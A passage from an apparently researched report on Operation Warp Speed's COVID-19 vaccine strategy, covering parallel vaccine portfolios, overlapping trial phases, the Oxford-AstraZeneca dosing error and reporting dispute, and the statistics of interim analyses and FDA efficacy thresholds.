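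The case for building more depends on whether extra money could have produced extra vaccine in time. *Preparing for a Pandemic* estimates that the worldwide net benefit would be about twice as large if supply responded readily to higher prices. Capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded early forecasts, which suggests that supply could expand. But the long waits for materials and the failure in Baltimore show that a government could pay for capacity and still not get usable doses. Castillo and colleagues thought the need was too urgent to assume that a limit had been reached. They proposed asking companies to bid for the work, so that governments could find out how much more the companies could build and at what price.

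## Backing several vaccines at once

Testing several vaccines at once raises the chance that at least one is ready by a given date, even though none of them moves any faster. This differs from building a factory during a trial, which gets one vaccine to people sooner but doesn't make it more likely to work.

Suppose each vaccine has a 30 percent chance of working and each trial takes a year. A government that tests one, and tries another only if the first fails, has a 51 percent chance of a vaccine within two years. If it tests both at once, it has the same 51 percent chance within one year. But it always pays for two trials, even though the first vaccine would have been enough 30 percent of the time.

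### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson studied this trade-off at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In 1961 he illustrated it with a new fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer later reworked. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case finishing the aircraft takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes and at least one is good, it finishes a good one.

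| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

A second prototype costs $10 million and saves an expected $12 million, because it raises the chance of having a good design from 40 to 64 percent and a good design saves $50 million. A third prototype costs more than it is expected to save, so it is worth building only for the time it saves. Nelson valued a month at $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best number.

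Scherer added the patient strategy in the last row, which Nelson had left out. Under this strategy, the Air Force builds another prototype only after the previous one proves unsatisfactory. It is the cheapest and slowest option, and the best choice if finishing a month sooner is worth less than about half a million dollars.

Nelson (1959) argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. COVID-19 vaccines met all three conditions. *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, a paper on pandemic influenza, estimates that the early stages of developing a vaccine cost $31 million to $68 million and the whole process nearly $900 million. But Nelson's argument supports starting many vaccines and dropping most of them before the expensive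 stages. OWS paid for large trials and factories for several vaccines at once, which made sense only because each month saved was worth so much.

Scherer's calculations favour more attempts when success is worth more and when each attempt is less likely to succeed. Waiting for one attempt's result before starting another looks better if researchers learn from each failure, and worse if a second success would also be useful. In 2020 a second successful vaccine was very useful because no single company could supply everyone.

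The Manhattan Project, which Kadlec and Marks took as their model for OWS, began with five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. The centrifuge was one of the favourites in December 1941, but the government cancelled its production plant less than a year later. Scherer notes that the five methods changed rank several times between 1940 and 1943, so a planner who backed only the leader would have backed different methods in different years.

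### When candidates fail together

If n candidates succeed or fail independently, each with chance p, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If six vaccines each have an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent. Each extra candidate adds less than the one before. The second adds 21 percentage points and the sixth adds 5.

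But vaccines that work in the same way tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose the six come in three pairs, and both vaccines in a pair always succeed or fail together. The government then pays for six vaccines but has only three independent chances, so the probability that at least one succeeds drops to 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent.

One successful vaccine might not have been enough. OWS wanted 300 million doses and asked each company to show that it could make more than 100 million by mid-2021. If each company had made only that minimum, OWS would have needed three successful vaccines, and the chance of at least three from six independent candidates is 26 percent.

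Real vaccines fall somewhere between full independence and perfect pairs. *Preparing for a Pandemic* models this with four hurdles, and a vaccine must clear all of them:

- Some vaccine against the virus must be feasible at all (90 percent).
- The platform must work. A platform is a general method of provoking immunity that developers can reuse for different diseases. The economists gave messenger RNA a 60 percent chance, and protein and viral vector vaccines 80 percent.
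- The particular version of the platform must work (80 percent).
- The individual vaccine must work, and the company must be able to make it at scale. For a vaccine already in phase 3 this chance was 50 percent.

Vaccines on the same platform share the first two hurdles, and often the third. The table applies these chances to six vaccines in phase 3, assuming that those on the same platform use the same version of it.

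| Six vaccines | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Two on each of three platforms, ignoring shared hurdles | 84% |
| Two on each of three platforms | 74% |
| All six viral vector | 57% |
| All six messenger RNA | 43% |

A hundred more messenger RNA vaccines would barely have raised the last figure, because they would all have depended on the same unproven method.

Spreading money across platforms does not remove every shared risk. All six OWS vaccines trained the immune system to recognize the spike protein, so if that had been the wrong target, they would probably all have failed. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca also relied on the same Emergent plant in Baltimore, and its failures affected both.

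### How OWS chose its six

Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, the programme's director of vaccines, set out the strategy in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020). GAO lists the criteria. Besides the manufacturing requirement, a candidate needed strong data from animals or early human trials. It also had to be able to start phase 3 between July and November 2020 and produce an efficacy result by the middle of 2021. And it had to use one of the four platforms that OWS thought most promising:

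- **Messenger RNA.** The injection carries genetic instructions in a droplet of fat, and the body's own cells make the spike protein.
- **Non-replicating viral vector.** A cold virus that can no longer copy itself carries the instructions into cells.
- **Protein with adjuvant.** The injection contains the spike protein itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.
- **Replicating viral vector.** A weakened virus carries the instructions and does copy itself, so it reaches more cells.

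Perna told the Senate that the plan was to have two candidates on each of four platforms. The second candidate on each platform guarded against trouble at one company, and using several platforms guarded against a method that did not work. Perna also wanted a choice of vaccines for different groups, such as older people and children.

That would have made eight vaccines, but OWS announced only six, none of which used the replicating vector platform. The timetable is probably the reason. Merck had two of the leading vaccines of this type but did not begin testing them in people until the second half of 2020, when OWS wanted its candidates to start phase 3. Merck dropped both in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses.

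No vaccine licensed in the United States had used two of the remaining three platforms, messenger RNA and non-replicating vectors, but developers could adapt both quickly. The third, the protein platform, was slower but well proven, with vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus already in use.

### What happened to the six

| Vaccine | Platform | US phase 3 began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
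| Pfizer-BioNTech | Messenger RNA | July 2020 | EUA 11 December 2020, full licence August 2021 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | July 2020 | EUA 18 December 2020, full licence January 2022 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | September 2020 | EUA 27 February 2021, withdrawn June 2023 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | August 2020 | UK authorization 30 December 2020, none in the US |
| Novavax | Protein | December 2020 | EUA 13 July 2022, full licence May 2025 |
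| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | May 2021 | EU approval of a booster November 2022, none in the US |

The protein-based vaccines, which used a proven platform, finished last. Sanofi and GSK found in late 2020 that their vaccine produced too weak an immune response in older volunteers, and they had to reformulate it. Novavax had good results from its US trial in June 2021, but production and quality-testing problems delayed its application, and the FDA did not authorize the vaccine until July 2022. Most Americans who wanted a vaccine had received one long before then.

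AstraZeneca's vaccine became one of the most widely used in the world, but the company stopped seeking US approval in November 2022. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed only one injection and kept for months in an ordinary refrigerator, which made it useful for people who were hard to reach twice. The FDA restricted its use in May 2022 because of a rare clotting disorder, which regulators had also linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine.

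Vaccines of the same type tended to fare alike. The two messenger RNA vaccines succeeded within a week of each other, both vector vaccines worked but shared a rare side effect, and both protein vaccines were late. With only three pairs, this could partly be luck, and the two protein vaccines were late for different reasons.

CureVac's vaccine suggests that the platform alone does not determine how well a vaccine works. The German company, which OWS did not fund, had worked on messenger RNA since 2000, and the German government invested €300 million in it in June 2020. Its vaccine also targeted the spike protein and was delivered in droplets of fat. In June 2021, an interim analysis of its trial of about 40,000 people put efficacy at 47 percent. The final figure was 48 percent, or 53 percent for people aged 18 to 60, as Clinical Trials Arena reported. CureVac abandoned the vaccine that October.

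Comparing CureVac's result with Pfizer-BioNTech's 95 percent is not quite fair, because CureVac ran its trial later, against newer variants. PMLive reported that only one of the 124 cases the company sequenced involved the original strain. But variants are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine still protected people well in Israel after the Alpha variant became dominant there. CureVac used 12 micrograms of RNA per dose, compared with 30 for Pfizer-BioNTech and 100 for Moderna. It also left its RNA chemically unmodified, while the other two altered theirs so that the body would tolerate it better. Researchers have suspected that both differences reduced the vaccine's efficacy, but the trial could not separate their effects.

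CureVac's failure is a good reason to back more than one vaccine on a platform. A government that had backed only one messenger RNA vaccine, and had chosen CureVac's, would have missed both vaccines that the FDA authorized in December 2020.

### Did OWS waste money on the other four?

Pfizer and Moderna made well over 90% of the COVID-19 vaccine that Americans received. This does not necessarily mean that OWS should have backed only those two and saved the rest of the money.

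Nobody knew in advance that they would be the two. In spring 2020 the outlook was poor for all of them. According to Applied Clinical Trials, a model published that April gave about a 40 percent chance that no vaccine would be approved within 18 months, and a 93 percent chance that no more than two would. That autumn, the Center for Global Development's *When Will We Have a COVID-19 Vaccine?* used estimates from 16 experts to put the chance of an approved vaccine by the end of April 2021 at 50 percent. On average the experts expected the first vaccines to prevent just over 60 percent of disease, so there was also reason to keep others in reserve in case one worked better.

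A planner who used the odds in *Preparing for a Pandemic* to choose just two vaccines in phase 3 would have picked one viral vector and one protein vaccine. This pair had a 48 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 74 percent for all six. The FDA authorized no vaccine of either type in 2020.

Suppose the other four vaccines cost $2 billion each, about the size of Pfizer's first contract. The extra 26 points of success probability are then worth the money if having a vaccine instead of none is worth at least $8 billion ÷ 0.26, or about $31 billion. The same economists estimate that each month of earlier vaccination is worth $130 billion, so the United States would recover the $31 billion by vaccinating about a week earlier. The success rates are guesses, but the extra vaccines would be worth buying even if those guesses were far off.

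*Preparing for a Pandemic* recommended a much larger portfolio for the United States, of 27 vaccines, but the last few add little. Halving the budget would have cut the list to 18 and reduced the expected benefit by only about a sixth, from $923 to $775 per person. The model also uses a fixed price for capacity however much a country buys, which is hard to reconcile with the shortages of 2020. Given those shortages, OWS's choice of six looks reasonable, though two or three more might have been worthwhile.

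The economists concede that diversification was not critical in the end, because so many vaccines worked. The complaint about waste is stronger for money spent after the December results. By the time Sanofi and GSK began phase 3 in May 2021, the United States had two highly effective vaccines and plenty of doses. Another vaccine could still have helped against new variants or in other countries, but it was too late to make the first American vaccinations happen sooner.

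## Overlapping the trial phases

Backing six vaccines made it more likely that one would work, but each still had to go through three phases of human trials. Developers saved time by starting a later phase before the earlier one had ended. Phase 1 volunteers may return for blood tests for a year or more, but the common side effects appear within days and antibodies rise within weeks. A company can use those early results to choose a dose and start a much larger trial while it continues to monitor the first volunteers.

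Some information can't wait, because a mistake about it could spoil the large trial or endanger the people in it.

| Needed before the large trial begins | Can arrive while it runs |
|---|---|
| Which version of the vaccine to test | How long antibodies last |
| The dose, the number of injections and the gap between them | Results from the remaining phase 2 volunteers |
| A reliable way to measure the dose | Proof that full-scale factories make the same product |
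| Short-term side effects in each age group | Later safety checks on the first volunteers |
| Signs from animals that the vaccine doesn't worsen the disease | Animal studies of pregnancy, if the trial excludes pregnant women |

In *The early landscape of coronavirus disease 2019 vaccine development*, Sharpe, Gilbride and colleagues (2020), who work at the Oxford institute that helped develop AstraZeneca's vaccine, consider overlap ethical once the earlier phase has yielded enough data. They treat the added risk as mainly financial, so they think public or charitable funders should take it on. This is mostly right, but volunteers take on some of the risk too. In a typical phase 3 trial, about 15,000 people received a vaccine first given to people only a few months earlier, so a harm that took six months to appear would have affected far more people than in a slower programme. Developers limited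 this risk by enrolling older people later and by giving independent experts the power to recommend a pause.

### Pfizer's single protocol and Moderna's dates

A company normally writes a new protocol, the document that fixes a trial's design, for each phase, and then has to arrange approvals and hospital contracts again. Pfizer and BioNTech wrote one protocol for all three phases. Their US trial began on 4 May 2020 with two candidates, one encoding the whole spike protein and the other only the part that attaches to human cells. Small groups of younger and older adults received different doses of each. Both candidates produced similar antibody levels, but the whole-spike version caused milder reactions, especially in older people. The companies chose it in late July and began the large part of the trial on 27 July, 12 weeks after the first US injection. The four and a half months from Pfizer's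 first volunteer to its EUA are counted from the start of this large part, so they exclude the earlier testing.

Phase 2 almost disappeared as a separate step. The first 360 people in the large trial served as the phase 2 group and also counted towards the phase 3 result. Researchers examined their side effects and antibodies while enrolment continued.

Moderna ran its phases as separate trials, so its dates show the overlap more clearly. Phase 1 began on 16 March, phase 2 on 29 May and phase 3 on 27 July. The 600 phase 2 volunteers received two injections four weeks apart, with an antibody test four weeks after the second. The first volunteers did not reach that test until 24 July, three days before phase 3 began.

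Enrolment ran until early July, so if Moderna had waited for all of them, the last antibody tests would have been due in early September. Allowing a month for analysis, phase 3 would have started in early October, a little over two months later than it did. Waiting for the main phase 1 results before starting phase 2 would have added perhaps another month. Moderna therefore saved about three months compared with a company that hurried but finished each phase before starting the next, and about eight compared with one that also spent the usual six months reviewing phase 2 data.

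These are rough estimates. A trial that started in October would have collected cases faster, because infections were rising. But the FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety follow-up, so Moderna could not have made up much of the delay.

### Animal tests and earlier vaccines

Oxford's researchers tested their vaccine in mice, pigs and macaques while they were planning phase 1. Andrew Pollard, who led the human trials, says in a University of Oxford oral history that developers might normally test a vaccine in mice, study the results and then move on to primates, which takes several years. Finding a funder and making the vaccine might take another 18 months.

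Animal tests also protect volunteers, so overlapping them with human trials risks people's health as well as money. Mice given some experimental vaccines against SARS, a related coronavirus, had suffered lung damage when researchers later exposed them to the virus. Developers needed to know whether a COVID-19 vaccine would cause similar damage before giving it to thousands of people likely to be exposed to the virus. The macaque results for Oxford's vaccine were reassuring because vaccinated animals had less virus and less pneumonia, according to *Current State of the First COVID-19 Vaccines*.

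Earlier vaccines on the same platform supplied some of the missing safety evidence. Oxford had already tested its vector, based on a chimpanzee virus, in people in vaccines against influenza and MERS, another coronavirus. Its first COVID-19 trial could therefore enrol 1,077 people, far more than phase 1 usually involves. Moderna had a different head start, an existing partnership with BARDA that the agency redirected to COVID-19 in February 2020 (Johnson, White and Disbrow, 2022, *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*).

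Data from another vaccine can suggest that the platform is safe and indicate a sensible dose, but they can't show that the new vaccine prevents the new disease. The data must also be in a form the regulator can use. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September 2020 after a British volunteer developed a serious neurological illness. Most countries resumed within about a week, but the US pause lasted seven weeks. The FDA had asked for data from Oxford's earlier vaccines, and AstraZeneca took more than a month to provide them, according to Kahn (2021), in *AstraZeneca’s U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap*. The company said it had struggled to get the data from Oxford in an acceptable format.

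### A shared trial network

A phase 3 trial needs dozens of clinics with trained staff and willing volunteers. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, already funded networks of clinics for research on HIV and other infections. In spring 2020 it combined four of them into the COVID-19 Prevention Network, which worked on the US-backed trials of Moderna, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and Sanofi-GSK. Each trial enrolled volunteers at between 86 and 130 sites, including sites run by the companies' contractors. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes how the network worked.

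The companies ran their own trials but gave them similar main features. All five aimed for about 150 cases and used the same definition of severe disease. Different laboratories measured antibodies but calibrated their tests to the same World Health Organization standard. People could volunteer through a shared online registry. A single data and safety monitoring board of 11 independent experts oversaw all five trials and could see who had received vaccine or placebo, while the companies could not.

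One joint trial would have made comparison even easier, but the vaccines were ready at different times, so the first would have had to wait for the others. Matched protocols were a sensible compromise. The results were still not fully comparable because Johnson & Johnson left mild cases out of its main outcome and newer variants were circulating during the later trials.

It is hard to say how much time the network saved. Mena Lora and colleagues, several of whom helped run it, give no estimate. Pfizer tested its vaccine outside the network and finished first, so a large company could manage without it. Moderna, as a newcomer, probably gained more. At the network's US sites, 47 percent of volunteers in the first four trials came from racial and ethnic minorities, though some sites had to pause enrolling white volunteers to achieve this.

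### The Oxford-AstraZeneca trials

Oxford overlapped its phases more aggressively than Pfizer did. It began a combined phase 2/3 trial five weeks after its first human injection, and trials in Brazil and South Africa a month after that. Voysey, Clemens and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2*.

| Trial | Began in 2020 | Volunteers | Doses first planned | Control injection |
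|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, phase 1/2 | 23 April | 1,077 | One | Meningitis vaccine |
| UK, phase 2/3 | 28 May | 10,673 | One | Meningitis vaccine |
| Brazil, phase 3 | 23 June | 10,002 | One | Meningitis vaccine, then saline |
| South Africa, phase 1/2 | 28 June | 2,096 | Two | Saline |

One of the developers told The BMJ, in *How the Oxford-AstraZeneca covid-19 vaccine was made*, that Oxford initially planned a single dose because disease modellers expected a devastating first wave and one injection would protect people sooner. Then ten phase 1 volunteers who had received two doses showed much better immune responses. In late July Oxford added a second dose to the three single-dose trials, but thousands of people had already had their first, and the researchers had to wait for a new batch of vaccine. The median gap between doses was 36 days in Brazil and 69 or 84 days in the UK, depending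 on the group.

#### The half dose

A contractor made the batch that Oxford used to start the phase 2/3 trial. Two tests measured how much virus it contained. The test that shines light through the sample gave more than twice the reading of the one that counts genetic material. Oxford and the British regulator agreed to rely on the light test because phase 1 had used it. Its reading turned out to be too high because an inactive ingredient had interfered with the test, so volunteers who should have received 50 billion virus particles got about 22 billion.

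The researchers noticed that side effects were milder than expected and found within days that some participants had received a half dose by mistake. They changed the protocol on 5 June and kept enrolling, so the trial had two groups on different regimens. When the results came in November, the group given the half dose appeared to do better.

| Regimen | Cases, vaccine | Cases, control | Efficacy | 95% confidence interval |
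|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half dose, then full dose | 3 of 1,367 | 30 of 1,374 | 90% | 67 to 97% |
| Two full doses | 27 of 4,440 | 71 of 4,455 | 62% | 41 to 76% |
| Both combined | 30 of 5,807 | 101 of 5,829 | 70% | 55 to 81%* |

*Strictly a 95.8 percent interval, to allow for a later analysis.

The half-dose result rested on only 33 cases, all in people aged 55 or under, most of whom had waited about 12 weeks for their second dose. Voysey and colleagues compared this group with British volunteers of the same age who had received two full doses and had also waited more than eight weeks. Efficacy with two full doses was 66 percent, and the remaining difference could plausibly be chance. The longer wait may explain much of the original difference in efficacy. *Single-dose administration and the influence of the timing of the booster dose*, a later analysis of the same trials, found better protection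 when the doses were further apart.

AstraZeneca and Oxford led their announcement with the combined figure of 70 percent. Oxford wrote the plan for combining the trials after they had begun but before anyone analysed the efficacy data, and regulators accepted it. They agreed to include the half-dose group because its antibody levels were similar and because infections in Britain were then so low that separate results might have taken much longer.

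Still, the combined figure was an average of two regimens, and a patient would receive only one of them. Doubling the size of the half-dose group, with the same infection rates, would have raised the figure to 75 percent without any change in the vaccine. The useful result was the 62 percent for two full doses, which was above the 50 percent that the FDA wanted.

Conflicting explanations made matters worse. An AstraZeneca executive called the half dose a "useful mistake", while the chief executive said it was not a mistake. Oxford had called it "a potency miscalculation" in its own trial documents, according to a Reuters investigation carried by TRT World's *How Oxford’s Covid-19 vaccine went from leading the pack to trailing behind* (2020). Reuters also found that Oxford had not informed about 1,500 volunteers of the error, as Global News reported. A letter to them presented the change as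 a chance to learn how well different doses worked.

#### The dispute with the monitoring board

The US trial had a single regimen and a matched protocol, so it should have given a clear result. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced an efficacy of 79 percent, based on 141 cases up to 17 February. That night the monitoring board complained to the company and to government officials that AstraZeneca had chosen the figure "most favorable for the study" rather than the most recent and complete one. The next day the infectious diseases institute said publicly that the company might have used outdated information.

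The board had already called the 79 percent figure "unstable" because many possible cases still needed review, according to Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a reprint of a Washington Post report. With data up to 16 March, the figure was 75 percent, and 33 unresolved cases could have lowered it to 69 percent. AstraZeneca replied that it had set the February cut-off in advance. On 25 March it announced a figure of 76 percent, based on 190 cases, according to the University of Oxford (2021).

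Fixing a cut-off in advance is good practice, but it doesn't justify leaving out a newer, less favorable figure that the company already has. The board was right to object. It is less clear that officials needed to make the dispute public, since the correction was only three percentage points and nobody doubted that the vaccine worked. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, called it very likely a very good vaccine and worried that the episode would obscure that.

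#### How much was overlap to blame?

Overlapping the phases directly caused the change from one dose to two partway through the large trials, which led to uneven gaps between doses. It also made the measurement error more serious. The same error could have occurred in a slower programme, but a small phase 2 trial would probably have caught it before the efficacy trial began. According to Kahn, Oxford knew that the two methods disagreed and went ahead to avoid delay. The conflicting explanations, the letter to volunteers and the choice of the 79 percent figure had nothing to do with overlapping phases.

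Pfizer also overlapped its phases, but it settled the candidate, dose and schedule before starting the large part of its trial. Oxford began its phase 2/3 trial two months before Pfizer reached that point, yet announced its first efficacy results two weeks after Pfizer did. This was partly because infection rates in Britain were low that summer. Oxford's main analysis also counted only cases that began more than two weeks after the second dose, and most of its British volunteers had waited two months or more for that dose.

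## Interim analyses and the efficacy threshold

Low infection rates delayed the Oxford trials because a vaccine trial needs a certain number of cases, however many volunteers it enrols. Pfizer and Moderna therefore ran event-driven trials, with the final analysis planned for when a trial reached a set number of cases rather than for a set date. Pfizer chose 164 cases and Moderna chose 151.

Suppose a trial has 17,500 people in each group, 1.3 percent of unvaccinated people fall ill in a year, and the vaccine prevents 60 percent of cases. The trial would record about 320 cases a year and reach 164 in six months. If infections ran at four times that rate, it would reach 164 in less than seven weeks, and a company that had fixed a six-month deadline would get its answer more than four months later than necessary. If the company had instead fixed a seven-week deadline, it would have only about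 40 cases at the lower infection rate, too few to judge a moderately good vaccine.

The autumn surge in infections sped up Pfizer's trial. The trial had 94 confirmed cases by 4 November and 170 by 14 November, according to FDA's review, *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020). The trial continued after it reached its target number of cases because Pfizer planned to follow its volunteers for two years.

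A trial that ends after a set number of cases takes longer when the vaccine works better, because fewer vaccinated people fall ill. But it takes fewer cases to show that a very good vaccine works. Interim analyses, which examine the data before the planned end, let a trial report early when the result is already clear.

### Why extra looks need a stricter rule

Each interim analysis adds another chance of mistaking luck for a real effect. If researchers test a useless treatment once at the conventional 5 percent threshold, they have a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding an effect. If they analyze the data at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first "significant" result, the chance rises to about 14 percent.

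A small hypothetical vaccine trial shows how to prevent this. Suppose the vaccine is useless and the two groups are equal in size, so each case is equally likely to be in either group. The trial will collect 20 cases, with one interim analysis after the first 10, and its designers will accept at most a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly declaring success.

If the vaccine has no effect, there is a 1.07 percent chance that no more than one of the first 10 cases will be in the vaccine group, and a 2.07 percent chance that no more than five of the first 20 will be. Either test would be acceptable alone, but a trial that uses both would give an ineffective vaccine a 2.71 percent chance of passing at least one, which is over the limit.

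The remedy is to divide the 2.5 percent risk of a false positive between the looks. The set of results that count as success is called a stopping boundary.

| Vaccine-group cases that count as success | Error spent at 10 cases | Further error spent at 20 cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 of 10, or at most 5 of 20 | 1.07% | 1.64% | 2.71% |
| At most 1 of 10, or at most 4 of 20 | 1.07% | 0.39% | 1.46% |
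| None of 10, or at most 5 of 20 | 0.10% | 2.01% | 2.11% |

The second and third rules both stay within the budget but don't use all of it, because cases come in whole numbers. A vaccine with 80 percent efficacy has a 48 percent chance of passing at the first look under the second rule and a 16 percent chance under the third. By the end of the trial, its chance of having passed is 79 percent under the second rule and 90 percent under the third. Spending the budget early makes an early pass more likely, but it also makes the trial more likely to miss a vaccine that works. Designers usually spend little at first, which also makes sense because early data provide little information about side effects.

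### The FDA's two numbers

FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020) reprints the agency's June 2020 guidance to companies. Under that guidance, a vaccine's estimated efficacy in a placebo-controlled trial should be at least 50 percent, and the lower end of the confidence interval, adjusted for any extra looks at the data, should be above 30 percent. The FDA wanted the same standard at interim analyses, so a company could report early but not pass with a weaker result.

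A trial can meet either condition and fail the other. Golob and colleagues report an efficacy estimate of 60 percent, with an interval from 19.9 to 80.1 percent, from a small trial of Novavax's vaccine in South Africa, where a new variant was spreading. The estimate is high enough, but the data are too sparse to rule out a much weaker vaccine. CureVac's trial failed the other condition. Its final estimate was 48 percent, with a lower bound of 31 percent, which is fairly convincing evidence that the vaccine had some effect but not that the effect was large enough.

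An early analysis has fewer cases, so it needs a higher efficacy estimate to meet the same two conditions. With about 160 cases, an estimate of exactly 50 percent has a lower bound of roughly 30 percent, so it just meets both conditions. With only 50 cases, the estimate would have to be about 65 percent.

The guidance was not legally binding, and the choice of 50 percent was a judgment. Heidt reported in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines* that experts disagreed about whether it was too low or too high. A low threshold could lead to millions of people getting a weak vaccine and make it harder to test a better one, while a high threshold could rule out a vaccine that would have prevented nearly half of all cases when there was no alternative.

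The FDA seems not to have named a minimum figure before. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* described it as an apparent precedent. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, later reported that the FDA had dropped the 50 percent minimum from updated guidance. The threshold stayed in place through the 2020 trials, when companies might have been tempted to argue for a lower one.

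### Pfizer's plan and Moderna's

Both companies built the FDA's 30 percent into their tests, but they asked the question in different ways.

Pfizer used a Bayesian method, which starts with a rough assumption about the vaccine and updates it as cases arrive. Its statisticians calculated the probability, given the data, that the true efficacy was above 30 percent. According to Pfizer and BioNTech's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*, that probability had to exceed 99.5 percent at an interim analysis and 98.6 percent at the final one.

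Moderna used a frequentist method. Its statisticians asked how often a vaccine with only 30 percent efficacy would produce a result this good by luck. They spread their error budget using a standard formula:

error spent so far = 2 − 2Φ(2.24 ÷ √t)

where t is the fraction of the planned 151 cases collected so far, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula allows almost no error early on. It permits 0.015 percent by 53 cases, 0.74 percent by 106 and the full 2.5 percent by 151.

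The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Pfizer chose its thresholds to keep its overall chance of a false success at the same 2.5 percent. The table shows the estimated efficacy each company needed under its rule.

| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | About 44,000 | About 30,000 |
| Cases count from | 7 days after second dose | 14 days after second dose |
| Planned looks, with efficacy needed | 62 cases (68%), 92 (63%), 120 (59%) | 53 cases (74%), 106 (57%) |
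| Planned final analysis | 164 cases (52%) | 151 cases (50%) |
| Actual first look | 94 cases, efficacy above 90% | 95 cases, efficacy 94% |
| Actual final analysis | 170 cases, efficacy 95.0% | 196 cases, efficacy 94.1% |

Moderna's plan was stricter than Pfizer's at the start and slightly more lenient at the end. Under Pfizer's plan, a vaccine with a true efficacy of 60 percent had about a nine in ten chance of passing. One with a true efficacy of 50 percent had less than an even chance, so the trial was harder to pass than the FDA's 50 percent figure suggests.

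Both first looks came later than planned because infections were rising so fast. The delay did no harm to the statistics, because Moderna's formula depends on the number of cases at the time of the look. At 95 cases, it allowed a 0.47 percent chance of a false positive. Analysts can move a look as long as the results don't influence when they take it.

Pfizer's plan also allowed the company to stop the trial at either of the first two looks if the vaccine had less than a 5 percent chance of passing at the end. A separate team with access to the group assignments reviewed severe cases as they came in, to check that the vaccine wasn't making the disease worse. The stopping rule applied if so many more of the severe cases were in the vaccine group that chance alone would produce such a split no more than 5 percent of the time. That is much weaker evidence than the trial required for success,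 but missing a real harm could have injured volunteers, while a false alarm would mainly have delayed the trial.

### How far Pfizer cleared the threshold

Pfizer calculated its vaccine's 95 percent efficacy from 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports the same figure. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* gives the exact size of each group, and adjusting for this barely changes the result. The vaccine could have met the efficacy threshold with about 55 of those 170 cases in the vaccine group.

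The efficacy figure depends on which cases count. Pfizer's main analysis counted cases from seven days after the second dose, when the vaccine had had time to work. If the count begins at the first dose and includes people who may already have had COVID-19, there were 50 cases in the vaccine group and 275 in the placebo group, and efficacy falls to 82 percent. Between the two doses, it was 52 percent. Each figure is correct for the people and period it covers, so Pfizer had to choose its main analysis before seeing the data.

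According to the FDA's review, the main analysis left out 311 people in the vaccine group for important departures from the protocol, and only 60 in the placebo group. This imbalance deserves an explanation, but it can't account for the result. If many of the 311 had fallen ill, leaving them out would have made the vaccine look more effective than it was. But bringing efficacy down to 50 percent would have taken about 73 uncounted cases among them, or nearly a quarter of the 311, while less than 1 percent of the people on placebo fell ill.

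### The two-month rule

A vaccine could meet the efficacy threshold within weeks of the second dose, before anyone knew much about side effects that take longer to appear. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), published on 6 October, therefore also asked for other evidence, mainly a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, meaning that at least half the volunteers had reached that point. The FDA also wanted at least a month of follow-up for well over 3,000 vaccinated people, and generally at least five severe cases in the placebo group. It advised companies to time their interim analyses so that they could meet these conditions too.

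The rule made authorization before the presidential election on 3 November very unlikely. Pfizer's first phase 3 volunteers got their first dose on 27 July and their second three weeks later, so even they were not two months past the second dose until mid-October. The Trump administration held up the guidance for weeks, according to BioCentury's *Bourla, FDA leaders say two-month follow-up key to timing for COVID-19 vaccine* (2020). Two officials told NPR that nobody had blocked it and that it had simply gone through review, in a report KUNC carried as *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020).

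The FDA made its position public anyway by including its advice to companies in a briefing document for a meeting of its outside advisers. It issued the guidance itself hours later, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Trump called the rules "just another political hit job" in a tweet that Roll Call quoted.

Ten days later two senior FDA vaccine regulators, Krause and Gruber (2020), defended the rule in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They argued partly that most side effects appear within about six weeks, a point the FDA also made to GAO. Longer follow-up would not have caught harms too rare to appear in a trial of this size. They also wanted to know whether protection lasted. Some early antibodies peak two to four weeks after vaccination, so a trial that stopped then might measure protection at its highest.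 Two months was the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would not vanish almost at once.

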